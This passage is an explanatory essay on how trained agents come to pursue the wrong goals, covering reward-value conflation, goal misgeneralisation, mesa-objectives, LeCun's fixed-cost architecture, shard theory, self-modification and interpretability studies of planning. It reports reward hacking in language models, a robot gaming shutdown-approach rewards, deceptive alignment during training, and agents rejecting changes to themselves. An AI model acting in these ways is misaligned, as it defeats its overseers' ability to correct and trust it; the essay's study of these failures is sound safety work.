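A robot that maximises the proxy stays in the doorway. The handover still pays 20 times as much as a step in the doorway, but the robot can collect it only once every 52 steps. Any doorway reward above about 0.39, or 2% of the reward for the handover, has the same effect. (Potential-based hints avoid this trap, because without discounting a robot that stays put earns nothing from them.)

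The owner's error was to reward a state for what usually follows it. To measure such errors, Marklund and colleagues define the value of a state as the total reward, relative to the long-run average *r*\*, that the best policy collects from there:

$$V_*(s) = \lim_{\gamma \to 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(r(S_t) - r_*\right) \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right].$$

Only differences between values matter, so we can set the mail room's value to 0. The doorway then has a value of 18.3 and the handover 19.6. Although the doorway has the lowest reward of the three states, its value is nearly the highest because the best policy always follows it with a handover.

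A proxy *r̂* conflates reward and value if, after a change of zero point and unit, it is a mixture of the two:

$$c\,\hat r(s) + k = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta V_*(s), \qquad c > 0,\quad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

The number β is the degree of conflation. The proxy that gives 1 in the doorway has a β of about 0.10. The next table shows results for other values of β, with *c* set to 1 and the mail room at 0.

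| β | Proxy reward in the doorway | Average proxy reward for moving on | What the robot does | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.37 | Moves on | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.38 | Moves on | 0.37 |
| 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.40 | Stays in the doorway | −1.00 |
| 1 | 18.27 | 0.73 | Stays in the doorway | −1.00 |

Their Theorem 1 applies to any fixed degree of conflation above zero, however small. If *M* is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises a proxy with at least that much conflation has a true average of −1, the lowest possible. For a degree of 10%, their proof requires ε below 1/30 and *M* above 900. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since the courier already gets stuck when *M* is 20.

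A larger *M* makes the terminal goal more attractive but doesn't protect it, because the value of the doorway grows with *M* too. The doorway's proxy reward is roughly β*M* − 1, while moving on earns about ε*M* per step. The robot therefore gets stuck when β exceeds roughly ε + 1/*M*, which is 7% here, and raising *M* lowers this limit.

This is possible because the environment has some states with a high reward that the agent cannot visit often, and others with a high value but a reward well below average that it can visit without limit. If a parcel were always ready, a round would take three steps and moving on would earn 7 per step as measured by the proxy, so a reward of 1 in the doorway would do no harm. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version for later work.

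### Learning rewards from people's choices

An owner might notice a mistake in three handwritten numbers. It is harder to notice in a reward function that an algorithm has learned from people's choices, and the usual method of learning one tends to produce this mistake. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. A person sees two short clips that begin in the same state and end in different states, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and picks the better clip.
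2. People consider what the clip will lead to. Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that the person picks the first clip with probability σ(*V*\*(*s*₁) − *V*\*(*s*₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.
3. The learning algorithm assumes that the choice depends only on the rewards within the clips. It fits the probability σ(*r̂*(*s*₁) − *r̂*(*s*₂)).
4. With enough data, the two probabilities match only if the differences in *r̂* equal the differences in *V*\*.

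If the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, so β is 1. Suppose the courier's owner prefers a clip that ends in the doorway to one that ends in the mail room, because a handover comes next. The algorithm then assigns standing in doorways a reward 18.3 higher than standing in mail rooms. With ε at 1/50, the robot gets stuck whenever *M* is above about 1.02. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value, which does not help much if even slight conflation is harmful.

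A person's choices are ambiguous evidence of what they want. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. An assistant should cook more vegetables for the first person and look for healthier ice cream for the second.

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards and found what looks like this error. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high while the agent was on the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely instead of fetching the key. In Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth beneath a window where a suspect was hiding. Marklund and colleagues caution that such games probably don't meet their exact definition of conflation, though the learned rewards clearly include credit for expected later success.

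They also describe how an agent could avoid shutdown because it is rewarded for the steps towards shutdown as ends in themselves. Suppose the owner wants the courier to park and switch itself off at night, and the robot has learned a reward function that gives it reward for each step in that direction. The robot could then stay on all night, approaching the charger and backing away again to collect the reward for getting closer. This differs from the familiar worry that an agent will resist shutdown because it cannot achieve its goal once it is off.

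In theory, the robot could avoid this problem by using a different learned quantity, the advantage, as its reward. An action's advantage is its value minus that of the best available action, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative ones. Staying in the doorway has an advantage of about −1.37, so the robot would get a negative reward for staying there. Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that such rewards preserve the best policies. But when they trained agents on rewards that only approximated the advantages, the agents did poorly.

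Comparing the courier's heuristics with its utility function would not reveal these errors. The courier's search, value function and stored utility function would all favour the doorway, even though the owner would not.

### When the training data fit more than one goal

An agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal, because several goals may fit the training situations equally well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a proxy goal as a reward function that leads to similar optimal behaviour to the intended goal in most training situations, but radically different behaviour in some new ones. An agent that learns the proxy goal shows goal misgeneralisation.

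Training puts little pressure on an agent to pursue the true goal instead of a proxy if the two rarely call for different actions. The average loss from pursuing the proxy is the share of situations in which they differ multiplied by the loss in each one. In the dry building where the courier learned to prefer the short corridor, ignoring "wet" readings loses only 0.04 per delivery, compared with 5.75 in the original building.

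In the best-known demonstration, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then placed it at random. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level.

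The agent kept its skills but used them for the wrong purpose, which is more worrying than an ordinary failure in an unfamiliar setting. People would soon notice if a courier kept bumping into walls in a new building, but it might drive expertly to the wrong office for weeks before anyone noticed.

*Institutional AI* also describes an agent that had to harvest trees. While it was still clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward, so it learned to chop as fast as possible. Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree and went without reward for a long time before it discovered a sustainable rate.

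Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, tested for the same effect in language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models from three families on 1,266 of them. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the training set, while the options were shuffled in the other. The rewards were factually correct in both versions, since the models earned them only for the right option and the right format. The researchers then tested all the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

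Llama 3.1 8B scored 82% on the test after shuffled training and 31% after training in which A was always correct. In the second case it chose A on 94% of the questions. Qwen2.5 1.5B fell from about 67% to 26% and chose A almost every time.

Many of these models could still solve the problems. Mishra and colleagues counted the questions on which a model's written reasoning supported the right answer but the model picked a wrong option, usually A. They identified these cases using a second language model as judge and a simple check on the last number in the reasoning.

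| Model | Judge, after shuffled training | Judge, after "always A" training | Number check, after "always A" training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 1.7% |

The two measures differ widely for the 3B model, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. In each of these cases, though, the model had worked out the answer and a fast habit overrode it, so giving such a model more time to reason would not help.

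The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 72–80% of the time after the "always A" training, against 24–32% after shuffled training. When given a choice between a harmful action and honest work, it chose the harmful action in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. Although this was a single question, the swap shows that the model had come to favour the position rather than harm.

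Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not adopt the shortcut of always choosing A, though size alone did not predict which models would. One possible reason is that the shortcut raises a model's score by less if the model already solves nearly every problem. Always choosing A earned full marks in training, while a model that solved 82% of the problems without the shortcut would earn 82%.

"Choose A" is a goal only in a weak sense, since the models did nothing elaborate to arrive at A. The CoinRun agent comes closer to having a goal, because it overcame varied obstacles to reach the end of the level.

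### What training selects

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer a simple model of how correct rewards can select bad behaviour. They treat an agent as a mixture of *N* fixed policies,

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x),$$

where *x* is a prompt, *y* a response and *wᵢ* the probability of following policy *i*. A parameter η*ᵢ* controls each weight. If *rᵢ* is the average reward of policy *i* in training and *r̄* the average of the whole mixture, training changes the parameters at the rate

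$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Policies that earn more than the average reward gain weight, and eventually only those with the highest reward remain. The equation doesn't account for what a policy does outside the training situations. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that started with more weight pulls further ahead. So if a true goal and a proxy goal earn the same reward, which one wins may depend on which was stronger before this training began.

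To test this, Barzdukas and colleagues taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels. At first the model answered as each character about half the time and scored 40% under both labels. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, it always answered as Alice. Its score rose to 63% on these questions and fell to zero on the same questions labelled B.

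They also built a model whose policies depended on the year mentioned in the task. Training it on tasks from 2025 improved its performance on those tasks, but it still did poorly on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027. An owner who retrained such a courier every year on the previous year's deliveries would therefore still have a courier that did poorly on the current year's.

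Barzdukas and colleagues built the bad policies into these models on purpose and do not claim that ordinary training would create them. Their experiments show that rewarding good behaviour in training can strengthen such policies if they are already present.

### Learned objectives

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors considered a more serious possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Training searches for a policy that earns a high reward. If the task is varied enough, the most successful policy may itself be a program that searches for good plans, and this inner search needs some standard for ranking them. The paper calls this standard the mesa-objective, to distinguish it from the base objective, which training uses to select policies. Training checks only whether the mesa-objective leads to good behaviour in the training situations, not whether it matches the base objective.

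"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective, the goal it learned in training, is to maximize the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the robot can only collect dust by cleaning the floor, so it performs well. In a new house, it may vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. A robot with a fixed cleaning habit would not do this, because finding a new way to collect dust requires search. Learned search therefore makes an agent more capable, but it also makes a wrong objective more dangerous.

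Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author, drew the general lesson in his essay *Utility ≠ Reward*. The reward determines which systems training selects, but the resulting system need not pursue reward. A designer therefore cannot learn a trained agent's goals by reading the code that computed its rewards.

Hubinger and his co-authors also described deceptive alignment. A system with a different objective might understand that training would change it, and behave as its designers want until training is over to avoid being changed. This requires a system that knows a lot about its own training and cares about what happens later, so it doesn't follow from CoinRun or from a habit of choosing A. The 2019 argument was theoretical, and only empirical work can establish whether a particular trained system contains an inner search with its own objective.

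### The dispute over LeCun's fixed cost

A designer might try to avoid learned objectives by giving the agent an explicit utility function that training cannot change. LeCun's architecture does this with its intrinsic cost, which he argued must be immutable to keep the agent's behaviour from drifting.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes disputes that this is enough. He accepts that LeCun's architecture might lead to a controllable AI, but only if someone solves two problems.

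Nobody knows what to write into the fixed cost. LeCun suggests drives such as avoiding pain, keeping the battery charged, satisfying curiosity and enjoying the company of happy people. Byrnes points out that an agent that needs to stay charged has a reason to make sure nobody can withhold electricity from it. To score human happiness, a designer might have people label video frames, train a classifier on the labels and freeze it. But the agent could find scenes that the classifier rates highly and people would find appalling, such as patients so drugged that they constantly praise the machine.

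The critic is the second problem, and it would remain even if the intrinsic cost were perfect. The agent plans using the critic's predictions of future cost, which are based on past experience. A capable agent considers plans unlike anything it has done before, and its search will favour those whose cost the critic underestimates. This begins as the estimation error that search amplifies. But as long as the critic is wrong, the agent works towards the states the critic predicts will have low cost, so the goal it pursues in practice differs from the cost its designer fixed.

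LeCun's critic has a safeguard, since it learns from the intrinsic costs that the agent later experiences. This works for small, frequent mistakes, but not for plans that do irreversible harm the first time the agent tries them.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes that calls LeCun's architecture H-JEPA, proposes adding an "Altruism Controller". For each kind of situation, this module would record how much the agent's concern for people and its interest in things like power and resources usually contribute to its plans. For example, saving energy might normally dominate the choice of how to move an arm, while people's happiness might dominate the plan for a day. If self-interest dominated a day's plan, or the situation was entirely new, the controller would make the agent think again at a higher level or reconfigure the part that proposes actions.

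The reply would deal with plans that exploit the critic by adding components that judge whether a plan meets human standards in science, ethics and other disciplines. It concedes that people disagree about those standards and that the controller could fail. A commenter objected that it would be unclear what code to write even if only one person's standards mattered.

The proposal would probably catch some failures, such as a familiar kind of plan with an unusual motive. But the controller learns from past experience how to classify motives and recognise new situations, so it may be unreliable in the same cases as the critic. Byrnes's objection therefore still holds, though it shows only that nobody has given good grounds for trusting the design, not that every agent built this way would go wrong.

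The critic can also become a goal in a simpler way in this architecture. In LeCun's slides, the critic implements subgoals, and the planner applies the whole cost module, including the critic, to every state in an imagined sequence. If a designer took the diagram literally and added up the critic's predictions at every step, the agent would gain repeatedly from being about to succeed, like the courier in the doorway. Adding the critic's prediction only for the last state avoids this.

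### Shard theory

In all these accounts, the heuristics are meant to serve a goal. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, 2022) proposes that an agent's values consist of the heuristics themselves. A shard is a set of computations that similar past rewards have strengthened and that become active in certain contexts. For example, a toddler who enjoys juice comes to reach for it when it is in view. When the child later learns to plan, the juice shard biases the child towards plans that lead to juice. On this view, reward strengthens whatever produced it, and the agent need not want reward.

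A courier that learned this way would have no internal utility function. It might have one shard that steers it towards the short corridor and another that makes it gently handle parcels marked as fragile, and its choice would depend on which was more active. Its heuristics could conflict with each other or with the owner's utility function, but it would have no separate goal for them to conflict with.

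Brown and Young (2026) provide some relevant evidence in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, though they did not set out to test shard theory. They trained small neural networks to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Twelve agents learned one goal, and 96 learned a second goal after the first. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, including many it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 trials for each pair.

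The agents had not been trained how to choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses object *A* over object *B* with probability σ(score(*A*) − score(*B*)). They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. These predictions were correct for 89.7% of the remaining pairs. If an agent's preferences had run in cycles, no set of scores could have predicted them this well.

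The scores also depended on the order of training:

- Agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them.
- If both goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued it more strongly.
- They then valued the new feature of the second goal much less than they otherwise would have.

The persistence of old values fits shard theory well. A single agent had several separately learned attractions, and some lasted after their reward stopped. Mishra and colleagues found something similar when they trained their "always A" models for 200 more steps on shuffled questions. Some models recovered, but two runs of Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions.

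The consistency of the agent's choices fits shard theory less well. If one score per object predicts most choices, the agent's behaviour looks more like the product of a single utility function than of shards that take turns. But the contexts in the mazes varied little, so shards had few opportunities to behave differently. Shard theory is also informal, and it has no precise account of how shards combine when an agent plans or whether they would merge into one consistent goal as the agent became more capable.

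Much of the disagreement between these positions arises because they concern different designs. An agent that consults an explicit cost while planning has a goal that its heuristics can misrepresent. A language model trained by reinforcement learning doesn't need an explicit cost, since the reward is computed outside the model. Shard theory describes the second kind of agent better, and Byrnes's argument about the critic applies to the first. A courier with an explicit utility function could still contain shards in its fast policy, and these would determine its actions whenever it had no time to search.

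### Which part decides when the agent can alter itself

The difference between a utility function and a learned goal matters more if the agent can change its own program. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) compares three ways an agent could evaluate a change to itself.

A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have at that time. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but overlooks that changing this function would affect its later choices. A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts what it would do after the change.

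The next table is about the courier in the original building again. It covers the proposal to raise the value of a damaged parcel from −20 to 10, which would make the robot always take the short corridor.

| Agent | Expected average after the change | Expected average without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 8.25 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | 8.25 | 8.25 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 2.5 | 8.25 | Rejects the change |

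Everitt and his co-authors prove that an optimal realistic agent modifies itself only in ways that are harmless according to its current utility function. Hibbard's earlier proof rests on the same idea. A hedonistic agent will change its utility function to one that any future satisfies, and an ignorant agent may modify itself by accident.

Their agents are perfectly rational and have no heuristics, so they always judge a proposed change by the utility function. A three-part agent might judge it by a heuristic instead. Suppose the courier robot follows its rule "prefer the short corridor" on every trip, and the proposed change is to delete the rule and use the sensor. If the robot decides by its utility function, it accepts the change, which raises its average from 2.5 to 8.25. But if travelling down the short corridor has become a goal, and the robot decides by that goal, it rejects the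 change, because with the sensor it would use that corridor on only half its trips. In both cases, the robot will tend to keep the standard it uses to decide.

In LeCun's design, "immutable" means that training does not change the intrinsic cost. The reply that proposes the Altruism Controller acknowledges that a robot able to tamper with itself could also tamper with the "immutable" module. Calling the utility function immutable therefore does not settle which standard is in control.

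Even if a designer required the agent to use search and its utility function for every decision about its own program, those decisions would depend unusually heavily on heuristics, including those the agent may be deciding whether to replace. The courier robot's utility function scores completed deliveries, and a change to its program affects every later delivery. No search can follow them all to the end, so the robot has to estimate the value of the rest with its value function. It is safer to leave such changes to the owner, provided the robot has no other way to reach its own program.

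## Finding out which part drives an agent's choices

When the courier robot makes a bad choice, its owner can read the program to see whether the utility function or the heuristics caused it. Trained networks and animals have no readable program, and their behaviour alone fits too many explanations to show which part drove a choice.

### One behaviour, many possible goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a pair made up of a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair fits an observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. The paper focuses on human behaviour, but the argument works for any agent.

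Suppose someone watches the courier in the original building, where it takes the short corridor after every "dry" reading and the long one after every "wet" reading. At least four pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function | Why the pair fits |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest expected reward | On time 10, late 8, damaged −20 | Dry: 8.5 beats 8. Wet: 8 beats −3.5 |
| Picks the lowest expected reward | On time −10, late −8, damaged 20 | Dry: −8.5 is below −8. Wet: −8 is below 3.5 |
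| Follows the sensor, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | The rewards play no role |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the robot was seen to take, 0 for any other | The reward function copies the policy |

The robot in the second row wants to smash parcels but always chooses the worst action for that goal. Watching it in more buildings would not reveal this, because minimising −*R* leads to the same choice as maximising *R* in every situation. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because an assistant that adopted the second reward function and pursued it competently would use the short corridor only after "wet" readings.

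Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when several fit, does not single out the right pair. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Turning (*p*, *R*) into (−*p*, −*R*) takes only two minus signs, so the perverse robot is about as simple as the sensible one. The last two pairs are close to the simplest possible, because they need hardly any code beyond the policy, and no pair that generates the policy can be much simpler than the policy.

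Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account of a person is probably longer than that, since it has to specify every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what the person would pay for wine or for chocolate. This barely applies to the courier, whose real planner and reward function fit on one line, but the pair with the two minus signs is just as short.

The observer therefore has to make an assumption that goes beyond the behaviour. One such assumption is that the agent is roughly rational, so that it usually picks the better option. This rules out the perverse robot, but it also hides cases where the agent's choices diverge from its values. Suppose the courier follows its old rule and takes the short corridor even after a "wet" reading, when it has a 45% chance of damaging the parcel. An observer who trusts its judgement, and knows that it values an on-time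 delivery at 10 and a late one at 8, would mistake the heuristic's error for a preference and conclude that the courier values a damaged parcel at 5.6 or more.

Another assumption concerns the goal, for example that nobody wants parcels damaged. A third concerns the algorithm. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely combination can beat her hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls. This makes sense if she wants his money and judges her chances by the cards, but also if she wants to flatter him by losing and judges her chances by his confidence. Her choice doesn't distinguish these explanations, but her algorithm would, because it would either compute her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is high, or compute it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is low.

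We can read the program this way only if we know that the variable called "chance of winning" really represents that, but the variables in a trained network have no names.

### Changing the value of an outcome

A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food, or it may press out of habit. In the early 1980s the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a way to tell the difference, called outcome devaluation. *Investigating habits* and *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describe the design:

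1. Rats learn to press a lever for food, with either moderate or extensive training.
2. The experimenter makes half of them averse to the food, for example by pairing it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The other half go through a similar procedure with a different food.
3. All the rats return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

The last step, withholding the food, is essential because a rat that still received food could learn from scratch that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Without food, the rat has a reason to press less only if it combines two things it learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now bad.

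After moderate training, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others. After extensive training, the aversion no longer affected pressing, as *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* summarises. The moderately trained rats seem to have predicted an outcome and evaluated it, while the extensively trained rats seem to have followed a stored ranking of actions that no longer depended on the outcome.

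The amount of training does not reliably indicate whether behaviour is habitual, though. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats trained to press for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but rapidly became insensitive when the appearance of the lever signalled the start of each trial. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if devaluation is incomplete, a subject that still wants the outcome keeps working for it, and the experimenter mistakes goal-directed behaviour for a habit.

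The courier's owner can devalue an outcome exactly by editing its utility. Suppose an on-time delivery is now worth 8, the same as a late one. After a "dry" reading, the short corridor is worth 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × (−20) = 6.6, down from 8.5, while the long corridor is still worth 8. A robot that evaluates outcomes should switch to the long corridor, while one that follows its cached ranking should keep taking the short one. The owner has to run the test after a "dry" reading, because after a "wet" one the evaluating robot would take the long corridor even without the change.

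As with the rats, the robot must not learn from new rewards during the test. If it did, its cached value of 9.7 for the short corridor would drift towards the new true value of 7.7 in the dry building, where 2% of floors are wet. With a step size of 0.1, the cached value would on average fall below 8 after 19 trips, and the habitual robot would then switch too.

Devaluation changes the utility function and leaves the world model alone. The owner can also do the opposite. Suppose a new door slows the short corridor so much that every parcel sent that way arrives late. The robot discovers this on a trip without a parcel, when it earns no reward. The short corridor is again worth 6.6 after a "dry" reading, but now because the robot's predictions have changed. Four designs respond to the two tests in four different ways:

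| Courier | On-time delivery now worth 8 | New door in the short corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Searches, and scores outcomes with the stored utility function | Switches | Switches |
| Searches, but scores outcomes with learned values | Stays | Switches |
| Applies a learned rule that takes the owner's numbers as input | Switches | Stays |
| Applies a fixed rule | Stays | Stays |

The second robot resembles MuZero, which uses its network to score even finished games. This robot plans but would fail the devaluation test, so failing the test does not prove that an agent never looks ahead. The third robot passes the test without predicting anything, because it trained on many different sets of numbers.

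A large enough rule could pass both tests if its training had covered both kinds of change. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, every pattern of behaviour fits some planner without real foresight. The most informative tests therefore use changes that training cannot have covered. The owner should also repeat them under time pressure, since a robot that searches only when it has time would fail when rushed.

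### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, can check for planning more directly. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a program built like AlphaZero, with the program's search removed. The network alone reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It might do so by recognising patterns in the present position or by considering future moves internally.

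They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, in which one sequence of moves is clearly best. The first move in such a sequence is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's again. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, which makes it possible to look for information about the third move on the square where that move ends. Three experiments found it there:

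- **Replacing the information.** The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different solution. They then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original. In layer 10 of 15, doing this for the third move's square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's square, where large effects are unsurprising, the most influential other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.
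- **Cutting a connection.** One component of layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. It had a much larger effect than cutting the component's other 4,095 connections together.
- **Reading the move.** A simple classifier, or probe, predicted the third move from the internal numbers with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a network with random parameters.

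The first two experiments are stronger evidence than the third because interventions show that the network's choice depends on the information, whereas a probe shows only that the information is present. But the puzzles favour positions that are hard to solve without looking ahead, and the experiments follow a single line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about several lines of play, though this varies greatly with the position.

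Finding look-ahead in a network does not prove that it determines the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network had the right move at some earlier layer but replaced it with a wrong one by the end. It solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same selection criteria. Jenner and colleagues' experiments gave similar results on the puzzles it got wrong, with somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead was still working.

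In 87.3% of the puzzles Leela failed, the solution involves a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quieter move. Yet in 97.0% of these puzzles, Leela's value function rated the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen one. The network's fast policy ranked the winning move too low and overrode the value function, which ranked it correctly.

To test whether a learned preference for safety was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's internal numbers so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its moves. The network then solved 71.7% of the lost puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let it solve 519 that it had previously failed, but it failed 129 that it had previously solved, so the preference for safety sometimes helps.

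The training objective did not cause these failures. The network learns to imitate the results of search, and when the researchers ran that search on the lost puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its simulations went to the correct move. The network had probably learned to play cautiously, which suits ordinary games but not these positions. With enough search, the complete program finds the right moves, but it needs more search than it would with the policy from the second-to-last layer.

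### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban-playing network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Unlike Leela, which learned from a program that searches, this network learned from rewards alone, with no built-in world model or search procedure. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues call the network a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

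Researchers looked for plans in a game-playing network by training a probe to predict, for each square of the board, the direction in which the network would next push a box off it, if ever. A second probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. Both probes were much more accurate when given the network's internal state than when given the visible board, so they were not simply solving the level themselves.

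The decoded arrows usually join up into routes from boxes to targets. As the network computes, a route grows forward from a box and backward from a target at the same time. In one example, the network starts with an obvious route, finds it blocked and constructs a longer one. When the researchers altered the internal plan, they could make the agent carry out the altered version. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is more qualitative and depends mostly on examples like the blocked route.

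*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly works out the mechanism in a Sokoban network trained in the same general way. The network stores planned pushes in its memory, using particular channels for each direction. The connections between these channels encode how each action changes a position, which makes them part of a learned world model. An obstacle produces negative values that travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can emerge.

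A network can therefore develop a partial world model and a kind of search when its designer provides neither. These experiments don't establish that it also has a separate utility function, because the goal is the same in every level of Sokoban and every game of chess. To find out whether the network stores its goal separately, researchers would have to change the goal and see whether the network can use the same predictions to pursue the new one.

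### Recovering a world model from choices

Researchers cannot always access a network's internal numbers. The theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, requires only the agent's choices, if the agent can pursue many different goals.

In this method, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a courier robot will carry out any goal its owner states, and the owner wants to know how often it thinks a wet short corridor damages parcels. For the next 100 trips down that corridor, the owner lets the robot press either a left button, which commits it to ending up with at most *k* damaged parcels, or a right button, which commits it to more than *k*. A competent robot presses the button for whichever result is more likely. If half of such trips damage the parcel, it presses right when *k* is 49 and left when *k* is 50. The owner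 can infer a probability of about 50% from these presses without watching a delivery.

Let *P* be the true probability of a transition and *P̂* the estimate that the method recovers. The theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The number *n* is the longest sequence of sub-goals the agent can handle. The failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible chance. The courier's 100 trips involve 201 sub-goals, because it presses a button once and then, on each trip, must reach the corridor and get a particular result. If δ is 0.1, the estimate for the wet corridor is off by at most about 5 percentage points. For something that happens on only 1% of trips, the error can reach slightly more than 1 point, so the robot could believe that it never happens and still satisfy the theorem.

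This method avoids the ambiguity between planners and rewards because the owner knows the robot's goals, having stated them, and assumes that the robot is good at achieving them. An observer normally can't rely on either. With the goal and the policy fixed, only the model of the world remains unknown.

Richens and colleagues prove an exception for agents that care only about the next step: even a perfect one need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. For longer goals, they tested a simplified version of the method on a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

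*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* shows that the result still holds for agents that choose their actions at random, provided that δ is below one half. It also narrows the range of goals the agent has to master to those built from two alternatives, with an error of order (log *n*)/*n*.

The agent does not necessarily plan with the recovered model, since an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would also satisfy the theorem. The method recovers how the world really works, which may not be what the agent believes. If one assumes instead that the agent chooses well according to its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs. An owner who suspects that the agent's world model is faulty would need this second version.

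### Utility functions fitted to language models

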